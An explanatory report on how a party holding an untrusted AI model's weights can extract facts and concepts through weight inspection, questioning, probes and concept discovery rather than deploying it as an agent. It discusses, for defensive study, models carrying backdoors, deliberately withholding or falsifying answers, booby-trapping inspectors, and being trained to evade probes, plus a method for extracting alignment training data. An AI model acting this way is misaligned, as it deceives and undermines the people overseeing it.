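# Extracting knowledge from a captured AI model without running it as an agent

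## Using a captured model without letting it act

A captured model is an AI model whose full weights are held by someone who did not build it and does not trust it. The weights are the numbers set by training, many billions of them in a large language model, and together with the code that multiplies them they are enough to run the model. The holder, who wants the knowledge in the model, might be a state that stole it from a rival, a company that took over a competitor, or an AI system that defeated another one. All of them face the same technical problem. The weights contain valuable knowledge that the rival spent a great deal to produce, but they may also encode aims, whether or not anyone intended them.

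The holder of a captured model has three options. It can deploy the model as an agent, which makes full use of the model's abilities but carries the full risk that the model is working for someone else. It can discard the model, which is safe but wastes everything in it. Or it can try to extract what the model knows without ever letting it act. Extraction only makes sense if the model's knowledge can be separated from its aims, at least roughly, and the holder can't assume that this is possible.

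Most of the relevant evidence comes from open-weight models rather than captured ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone on the internet can download. Someone who downloads one is in nearly the same position as someone holding a captured model. That person usually lacks the full training data too, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights*. This makes the model harder to examine, because many methods need inputs that resemble its training data.

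### What the weights hold

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes the text so far layer by layer, using weights that stay fixed from one input to the next. The numbers it computes are called activations, and they are different for every input. It then outputs next-token probabilities, one for every token that could come next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so generating a long answer means repeating the same short computation many times.

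Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. If the examples are another model's outputs, that model is the teacher and the one being trained is the student. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this distillation, and mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a single property from activations, such as whether a statement in the input is true. A trait is a disposition that shows across many inputs, such as a preference or a tendency to deceive. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a specific trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass every test that omits the trigger.

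The holder wants the facts and skills in the captured model's weights but fears its goals. Suppose the model designs chemical syntheses. It may know the yield of a reaction, which is a fact, and be able to plan a ten-step route to a new compound, which is a skill. It may also favour routes that depend on materials only the rival sells, which would reflect a goal. The holder can get the yield in one answer and check it in a laboratory. The skill is harder to identify because it only shows when the model exercises it over many steps, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that current methods mostly explain predictions at a single step. The goal is even harder to identify because no single output reveals it, each route may look reasonable by itself, and the holder may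 never try the inputs that would expose the pattern.

A model's file doesn't label what each number does. According to Sharkey and colleagues, single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, are no easier to interpret. The same researchers describe experiments in which fine-tuning hid a capability and simple changes to the model restored it. A captured model's failure to answer a question is therefore only weak evidence that the answer isn't in its weights.

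### Five degrees of use

Between deleting the file and deploying the model there are several stopping points. In order of how much the holder lets the model do, the degrees of use are:

1. inspecting the weight file alone, as a piece of data
2. feeding in inputs and reading the activations, while ignoring the output
3. taking single answers to single questions
4. collecting long worked solutions, such as proofs, programs or chains of reasoning, often in bulk
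5. full agency, where the model chooses actions, uses tools and sees their results over many steps

Every step except the first runs the model, so extracting knowledge without running it as an agent can still involve running it. At every step short of full agency, the holder withholds tools, memory between runs, and feedback from the world. The outputs still reach people, who may act on them, and other models, which may learn from them.

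The holder can withhold these things because agency depends largely on what someone builds around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent as a model that someone has configured to plan, reason and use tools repeatedly, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* separates the model from the system that combines it with other components. The holder decides what that system includes. However, the dispositions in the weights come from the rival's training and are present at every degree.

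Reading the weight file alone would be the safest way to learn from a captured model, but so far it has yielded the least. *Mixed Signals* (2026) gave language models the weights of networks for reading brain and heart signals, and none of the language models could tell what a network had learned to do. The best score was 0.33, compared with 0.29 on untrained control networks. One language model usually recognised the dataset from the electrode layout and sampling rate, then named that dataset's best-known task whatever the weights contained.

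A language model can be trained to diagnose faults in other networks, on a very small scale. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer diagnostic questions about roughly 4,400 tiny networks with deliberate but harmless faults. They then tested it on backdoors, which it had not seen in training. When given a random pair of networks, one backdoored and one clean, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious 93% of the time for a standard kind of backdoor, and 81% of the time across four kinds, including some designed to escape detection. At the setting that caught 94% of the standard backdoors, it also flagged a fifth of the clean networks. The networks had about 2,000 parameters each, and the method takes too much computation beyond a few million. It answers questions about anomalies, such as whether a network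 has dead neurons, but does not give the holder any of the network's knowledge.

An earlier phase of the same work shows how close the first degree is to the second. The language model learned to predict a tiny network's output on a given input from the network's weights, with 99% accuracy when ordinary code did part of the arithmetic. Predicting outputs this way is running the network on different machinery, so a holder who did it would have moved to the second degree or beyond.

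A holder can learn more from the model's file by comparing it with a related model. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its fine-tuned version and looked at the directions in which the two differed most. These directions corresponded to behaviours that fine-tuning had added. In commercial models, the method revealed a focus on mathematical problems, emoji and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But it requires the base model, which a holder may not have if the captured model was a rival's secret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that single weights also appear interpretable in some networks, but only those whose training forces most weights to zero. A captured model is almost certainly an ordinary dense one. Even for the sparse networks, testing an explanation meant deleting the weight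 and running the model to see whether performance dropped on the inputs the explanation predicted.

The holder can see far more by feeding the model inputs and reading its activations. *Glyph* (2026), for example, is a tool for finding medical knowledge inside a model of clinical data. Of the concepts it drew from radiology reports and linked to later disease, 88.6% met its standard for being interpretable, and most of the interpretations held up at two outside sites. Its makers expected a high rate because radiology reports state their findings in words.

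Methods that read activations are limited by the inputs someone chooses. Kabra and colleagues call such methods reactive because they describe what the network computes on a given input, so a backdoor stays hidden until the trigger is in the text. They cite work on cryptographic backdoors that no polynomial-time method can trigger, so trying more inputs would not be enough against a sufficiently careful rival. This is the main reason to keep working on the weight file despite the meagre results.

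**Answers and worked solutions.** Taking answers from a system that never acts is an old proposal in AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the idea of "tool AI" in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, the user decides whether to drive it, and the software has no reason to trick anybody. The holder of a captured model can't assume the same about that model. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* raises a problem that applies even to an honest tool. If a user asks for the best plan within the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may well involve using it as an agent. A person would still have to approve the plan, but the summary they read may leave out that drawback.

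Long worked solutions convey more of the model's skill than answers alone because they show the steps. They also leave the model less constrained, because it can use its own earlier text as working memory within a run and people can't closely read thousands of solutions. Training a student model on the solutions passes on any errors or slant in them. The student can even pick up a teacher's trait from outputs that have no visible connection to it, which researchers call subliminal learning.

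### Microscope AI

The best-known argument for staying at the second degree comes from Chris Olah, who was leading an interpretability team at OpenAI when Evan Hubinger described his position in the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah thought that people worried about AI safety had accepted too readily that the field must build agents. He proposed instead to train a predictive model on a dataset, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and let people (or some automated process) act on those insights. Olah credited the term for this approach, "microscope AI", to Nick Cammarata and much of the thinking behind it to Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen.

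A microscope is useful for the knowledge that a user can read directly from inside it, whereas an oracle or a tool is useful for its output. In Olah's comparison, Google Translate is the oracle, and the microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate contains implicitly. A linguist using that interface might learn how two grammars correspond without asking for a translation.

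A captured model that never answers has fewer chances to mislead, but part of the safety case for microscopes doesn't carry over to it. In the discussion under evhub's post, a commenter named Ofer pointed out that a microscope also comes from a training process and is set apart by how people use it afterwards. Ofer concluded that only safe training procedures should produce microscopes. The holder of a captured model had no say in its training, and the rival may well have trained it to act. Olah agreed in the same discussion that agents from reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for actions, raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models that only learn to predict. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, attributed a microscope's safety to the fact that it doesn't model the consequences of its outputs, and warned that an ambitious misaligned system could leave "manipulative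 booby-traps" for whoever inspects it. The holder has no guarantee that a captured model doesn't model those consequences or contain such traps.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, proposed Go as a test of whether microscopes find anything. Players had by then had free access to superhuman Go programs for a couple of years. They had learned a lot from the programs' moves and estimates of who was winning but, as far as Filan knew, nothing from the internals. That is a point in favour of taking a model's answers instead of studying its internals. The record has improved since, and Sharkey and colleagues list several successes, including new chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to top grandmasters. They add that few scientists can do this work, because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself. Olah also expected interpretability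 to get harder somewhere past human-level performance, as models moved on to concepts alien to people, so microscopes may work worst on the captured models most worth studying.

### The competitiveness objection

Olah conceded that microscopes are unlikely to compete with agents, so he was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability. He largely accepted the argument in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which has one part about economics and another about intelligence.

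The economic half is about people slowing the work down. If human reading and approval take up a fraction *h* of a process's time, then making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/*h*. If they take half the time, the process can at most double in speed. People's contribution may also stop justifying the delay. In "advanced chess", where a human plays together with a program, the human partner at first helped a good deal, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

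Acting also makes a system smarter. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool, because it can always choose only to answer, and that it does better wherever actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. The Go program AlphaGo started by predicting human moves and became superhuman only once it played against itself.

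This second half is somewhat weaker when the model already exists. Much of it concerns how a system becomes capable, and the rival has already done that work. Whatever the captured model learned by acting is now in its weights, where the holder may be able to reach it with questions and probes. The holder gives up what the model could gain by acting during use, such as fetching a missing piece of data or testing a guess and trying again. That part is large and growing. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 its agents finished, unaided, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A holder with good agents of its own can recover much of the difference by giving them the extracted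 knowledge. The economic half applies in full for as long as people have to check the output.

The reply to Gwern in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is that if interpretability tools are really good and the largest AI coalition is well ahead of the next, it could stay with microscopes for quite a while, perhaps long enough to work out how to align agents. A holder that has just defeated its only serious rival is in about that position and has time for a slower method. But a holder that stole the weights because it was behind has the most to gain from what the model knows and the least time to extract it safely, so it will be the most tempted to skip straight to deployment.

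## Getting facts out with questions and probes

Facts are the easiest thing to extract from a captured model. The holder lists what it wants to know, such as the yields of a few thousand reactions, and asks the model about each one in several wordings and in separate runs. It then scores the candidate answers by how often they come up, by the probability the model assigns them, or with a probe that reads the activations. Finally, it checks a sample of the answers against evidence from outside the model, in this case by running some of the reactions.

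The list of questions is hard to write when the holder doesn't know what the rival found out. The largest extraction projects get around this by using each answer to generate further questions.

### Turning a model into a database

GPTKB is a series of databases that academic researchers built by questioning OpenAI's models. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method as a kind of crawling. A program starts from one name, in this case the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asks the model for facts in the form of triples. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "BMW, founding location, Munich". The model then picks out the objects that are themselves named things, and the program asks for facts about each of those, and so on outwards. Three runs have reached more than a million entities:

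| Version | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 |

The third run cost the most per triple, just under two hundredths of a cent, and was by far the slowest, taking 70 days compared with 27 hours for the first. The researchers had no access to the weights and paid for every question, so someone with the weights and some computing power could do at least as much.

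A database's size doesn't show how accurate it is. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presented the second database as a way to explore what GPT-4.1 knows. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested it by giving another language model some web search results for each triple in a sample. That model judged 75% of the triples true. GPT-4.1 gets about 90% on MMLU, a common exam-style test of general knowledge, so the benchmark had made the model look more reliable than it was.

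The researchers also examined 50 triples they could not verify. In 32 of them the object was wrong, and it was mostly something closely related to the right one. For example, the database had William McKinley representing Ohio's 7th congressional district instead of the 17th. Errors like this are a particular problem for a holder because they look right to anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

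Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, removed one source of error by giving every entity its own identifier and a short description. "Munich" can mean the city or the Steven Spielberg film, and a program that uses only names confuses the two. The database built from names alone listed 365 members of the Eurozone, while the one with descriptions listed 30. The real number is 21. People who checked 200 triples from the new database judged 94.5% of them true and 2% false.

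Some of the improvement over the earlier 75% may come from how the triples were checked. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, an automatic judge rated 92.8% of triples true when it saw the description of the subject and only 80% when it didn't. A holder should therefore store each answer with its context.

Both databases are also incomplete, and not just because the runs stopped. Ghosh and colleagues found that v1.5 recorded only 16% of marriages in both directions. When they asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing reverse entries, it gave the right name 9% of the time, no name 13% of the time and a wrong name otherwise. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the original GPTKB paper, warns that the results depend on how the questions are worded, so any such database is a lower bound on what the model knows.

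A more serious limitation for a holder is that the accuracy figures come from checks against the web, and facts on the web are the ones it least needs from a captured model. About 37% of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 are missing from Wikidata, a very large public database. The checkers could still confirm that 90.5% of these exist, compared with 96% of all entities, so most of the obscure entities had left some trace online. Neither figure covers facts that appear nowhere in public, so the holder has to measure the error rate for those itself.

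### Recovering memorised text

A holder may want the text of something, such as a laboratory protocol or a program's source code. Models reproduce some of their training text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models to measure how much they had memorised of 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through each book.

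The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is normally tiny. Even if a model gave every token a 90% chance, a 50-token passage would have a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least 0.1%. To see whether chance could produce such a score, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came within ten orders of magnitude of the threshold.

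Most models had memorised little of most books, with some extreme exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the passages it had at least a 1% chance of generating covered 91% of the book. When the researchers gave the model the book's first few words, it reproduced nearly all of the book almost verbatim. A captured model may therefore hold a particular document in full even if it has memorised little on average.

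The calculation needs the true text, though, so it can only confirm that a model has memorised something the holder already has. To get unknown text out, the holder has to let the model write and then judge the result. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way to start the model writing. Chat models learn to recognise special markers around each turn of a conversation, and developers usually add these markers only in the later stages of training. The researchers gave OLMo 2 13B only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote questions and answers that closely resembled data from its later training stages.

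OLMo's developers had published that data, so Barbero and colleagues could compare the generated examples with it. Many were near copies with different numbers or answer options, which a letter-by-letter comparison would have missed. They estimate that such comparisons undercount this kind of memorisation at least tenfold. The method requires control over the markers, which a holder has but companies don't normally give their users. It recovers the examples that a developer chose to improve its model, and these can be among the developer's most valuable secrets. A holder can also train another model on them, which is a form of distillation.

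Researchers can easily overestimate how much text they have extracted. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books from fine-tuned models. That paper counted any match of five consecutive words, while the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. It also prompted the models with detailed summaries of the target passages and pooled 100 attempts at each one. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real. The holder of a captured model faces a similar danger, because a capable model given most of a document's content in a prompt will write something convincing whether or not it ever saw the document.

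### Facts that a plain question misses

When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or the question may have failed to bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished these cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 language models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the original article, and as known only if the model also correctly answered four questions about it, two in the original direction and two reversed. They collected eight answers to each question and required a majority of the gradable ones to be right.

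The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Reversed questions caused much of the trouble. A model might know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band when given the venue. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers made the reversed questions multiple-choice. Difficulty with reversed questions is probably partly why GPTKB v1.5 lists so many marriages under only one spouse.

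These results suggest some easy improvements for a holder. It can put a question at the end of a passage written in the style of the document where the fact probably appeared, ask in both directions, offer a list of options and let the model reason. However, a model that reasons may work out a plausible answer from other facts instead of recalling the one in question. Wikipedia is also a favourable case, since developers tend to give it priority in training. The models encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, frequently by more than 25 percentage points. A rival's private results may well be as hard to recall as the obscure facts, or harder.

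### Ranking answers with a probe

If a model recognises answers that it can't produce, its activations may contain more than its outputs. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure the difference, and began by defining knowledge in a way that applies to both. For each question they collect right answers and plausible wrong ones, and some method gives every answer a score. The model's knowledge of the fact, according to that method, is

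*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

Suppose a question has two right answers, with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and five wrong ones, with scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives ten pairs. The first right answer scores higher than all five wrong ones and the second scores higher than four of them, so *K* is 9/10, or 0.9. A *K* of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare methods whose scores mean different things.

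The researchers call a scoring method external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The three they tried were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Their internal method was a linear probe. After the model has processed a question and an answer, the probe multiplies each activation at one layer by a learned weight and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external one.

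The probe's training set contained 2,000 questions for each model, limited to ones the model had answered correctly so that it very likely knew which answer was right. Each question supplied its correct answer as a positive example and a wrong answer, sampled from the same model, as a negative one. The training set excluded the test facts so the probe could not simply learn them.

The test covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe beat every external method for every model and kind of question. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external method (0.7 instead of 0.5, for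 example). The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3, so a holder can't assume any particular gain.

One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. In 1,000 attempts it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong answers. The scores were low, at 0.465 for "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 for "Volvo", with "BMW Group" just below that at 0.065. A holder who accepted only answers that scored above 0.5 would have rejected both right answers.

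On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it in 1,000 attempts. The figure drops to 7.2% if we count only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

In all these cases the researchers already had the right answer and added it to the candidates. A probe can only rank the answers it is given. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer wherever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. A probe is therefore most useful when the holder can list every possible answer, such as the twenty catalysts that might work in a reaction. For a question like who someone married, where Gekhman and colleagues count some 8.2 billion possible people, the holder needs another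 source of candidates.

A holder may not need a probe at all. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the pair correctly 89% of the time, without any training. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. Shifting the cut-off by a single fitted number raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point.

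Villuri and colleagues also studied the more usual setup, where models write their own answers. There, a simple classifier using ten visible features of the answer text matched or outperformed the probes. They conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already present in the outputs.

This makes 40% look more like the upper end of what to expect, but it doesn't overturn the result of Gekhman and colleagues, who tested a similar output score, the probability of "True", and found that the probe still did better. The tasks also differ, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, while the answer to a question about who made a bus has to come from the weights. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out some of the same knowledge as a probe. Since the holder can read both outputs and activations, it makes sense to start with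 the output probabilities, which need no labelled examples, and to train a probe for the questions where they fail.

### When the model may be withholding the answer

The wrong answers discussed so far come from poor recall, but a captured model may also have learned to give false answers on certain subjects, or to reply that it doesn't know. Random checks offer little protection against this. If one triple in 10,000 were deliberately false, a database the size of GPTKB 2.0 would contain about 3,800 of them, and a random sample of 200 would have only a 2% chance of including even one. Asking again in a fresh run doesn't help much either, because the learned behavior is stored in the weights, which are the same in every run. The holder has to check the specific facts it is about to rely on, starting with those that would do the most damage if false.

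Activations might help here, since a model trained to satisfy its evaluators may learn to give a false answer but still compute the true answer internally, with features that track what is true. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes it as extracting what a model knows when its outputs give incomplete information, and credits it to Christiano and colleagues in 2021.

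To test methods for recovering hidden knowledge, researchers need models that they know give false answers. *MechELK* (2026) uses "quirky" models, which researchers have fine-tuned to answer some questions wrongly while retaining the right answers. It measures how often a method recovers the right answer and how often it reports hidden knowledge where there is none. Frequent false reports would send the holder of a captured model looking for facts the model never had. Quirky models are probably an easy test, though, because their makers know what is hidden and a short round of fine-tuning may leave the original knowledge almost untouched. A rival with time to prepare could train a model against the probes that a holder would use.

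Comparing a probe with the output scores can help explain a model's bad answers. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases. If the output scores rank answers well but the final answers are bad, the cut-off is in the wrong place. If the output scores are no better than chance but a probe does well, the model computes a verdict that its output doesn't reflect, which is what successful withholding would look like. If both fail, there is nothing for a linear probe to find. Both failed when the researchers asked models to work out where an ant would end up after a long series of moves, which the models could not do without writing out the steps.

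The comparison is only as reliable as the probe, which learns from questions whose answers people already know. On those questions, the true answer is also the one a well-informed person would give, so a probe could learn to track either truth or expert opinion and get the same training score. The two may differ on exactly the questions the holder cares about. If chemists share a mistaken belief about a class of reactions, a probe that tracks expert opinion would rank the mistaken answer first, and the holder could discover the error only by doing the experiment.

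Probes carry over to new material in some tests. Villuri and colleagues got their 96% by training their probe on 29 forms of logical argument and testing it on a thirtieth, for each form in turn. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether misleading wording throws off the same kind of probe. Its probes read from a model's activations whether a request needs outside information, needs calculation, or would change anything in the world. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right on 94% of ordinary requests. Other requests had misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already contains the number it asks for. On these, the probes for all four models in the study beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so they were picking up more than the surface wording. These probes were not reading truth,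 but a holder could test a truth probe the same way, since a rival could choose misleading wording on purpose.

A holder can also test how well a probe transfers between subjects where the holder can check the answers. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which uses probes to detect questions that have no answer, describes a strict test that trains a probe on one subject, freezes every part of it, and applies it to another. The holder might train on reactions and test on the properties of materials. The labels still have to be right, because Villuri and colleagues found that labels from rough rules of thumb could produce an apparent signal that survived this kind of transfer test.

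*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes changing the model instead of reading it. The holder would train it on answers judged under several levels of scrutiny, tell it which level applies each time, and then ask for the answer that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The holder can't supply examples from an ideal evaluator, so this method also depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to answers people can't check.

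### Answers that need no trust

The holder doesn't need to trust the model when an answer can be checked independently. For example, if the holder asks for the factors of a large number, it can multiply them together to see whether they are correct.

The most striking example so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification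 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a later version with only 76,000 lines.

None of those checks relied on Claude being honest or well-intentioned. If a captured model had written the same file, the holder would have the same reason to believe the theorem. The holder would still have to trust the small program at the core of Lean that checks each step, and a person would have to read the formal statement, including its definitions and any added assumptions, to confirm that it is the Riemann hypothesis. These are far smaller jobs than reading the proof. The holder should also compile the file on an isolated machine, because Lean files can run code while they compile, and then verify the finished proof with a separate checker.

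Very little knowledge can be checked by formal proof. A proof in Lean establishes a statement about objects defined in its file, so it can't establish what happens in a physical experiment. Similarly, a proof about software covers only what its specification mentions. Checking the yield of a reaction, the name of a supplier or the location of a mineral deposit requires evidence from outside the model.

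Some useful answers are hard to find but easy to test. Chemists might need months to devise a ten-step synthesis but only a few days to try it, so the holder could get a route from the captured model and test it. If the compound comes out pure, the route works, whatever the model's aims were. But the experiment can't show whether the model passed over an equally good route that didn't depend on the rival's materials.

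## Getting out concepts that people do not yet have

Questions and probes only reach knowledge the holder can already describe. A holder can ask a captured chemistry model for the yield of a reaction, or train a probe on examples chemists have labelled, but neither works for an idea that no chemist has had. To extract such an idea, the holder has to first find a pattern in the model's activations, then work out what it means and whether the idea is true.

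Researchers have carried out the full process of extracting new concepts with a chess program and with a model that reads DNA from blood samples. Both are close to what Chris Olah called microscope AI, because the researchers looked for new knowledge inside the model.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is winning, and a search program uses those estimates to explore possible lines of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be read from the network's activations, even though it had seen no human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts that AlphaZero has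 and people lack.

They assumed that the network stores a concept as a direction, a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

To find a direction, the researchers started from a choice that AlphaZero had made. In any position the search program prefers one line of play and rejects others. If it prefers a line because that line builds up some concept, the concept's score should be higher along the preferred line than along a rejected one. With *z*ₜ⁺ for the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, *z*ₜ⁻ for those of the rejected line and *v* for the unknown direction, the problem is to

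minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v*·*z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Keeping the sum small pushes most entries of *v* to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best. Setting every entry to zero would satisfy all the conditions as written, so a working version has to require some margin. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

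Suppose a layer has three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) fits because 5 is more than 3, and (0, 0, −1) fits because −1 is more than −4. If a second preferred line has values of (1, 4, 3) and its rejected line has (2, 3, 2), only (0, 1, 0) fits both comparisons. Schut and colleagues likewise compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different depths, to make it less likely that a direction was noise or a mixture of concepts.

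They also chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the stronger one should take about 61% of the points in a match. The difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training. They concentrated on two layers where AlphaZero's own games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games.

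This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. However, the networks trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit may come from those positions being good training material in general.

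The other filter was for novelty. The researchers worked out the main directions in the activations from human games, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild each concept from a limited number of directions from one set or the other. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both. Because the filter compares against games that people have played, a concept that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could still pass as new. Someone holding a captured model would need a similar record of human work to compare against, such as published synthesis routes.

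### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each got a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied the lines AlphaZero preferred in the same positions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

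| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last row is slightly inconsistent, since going from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15 is a gain of 9 percentage points. A final score of 7 of 16 would match both the reported gain and the rise from 38% to 44% in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

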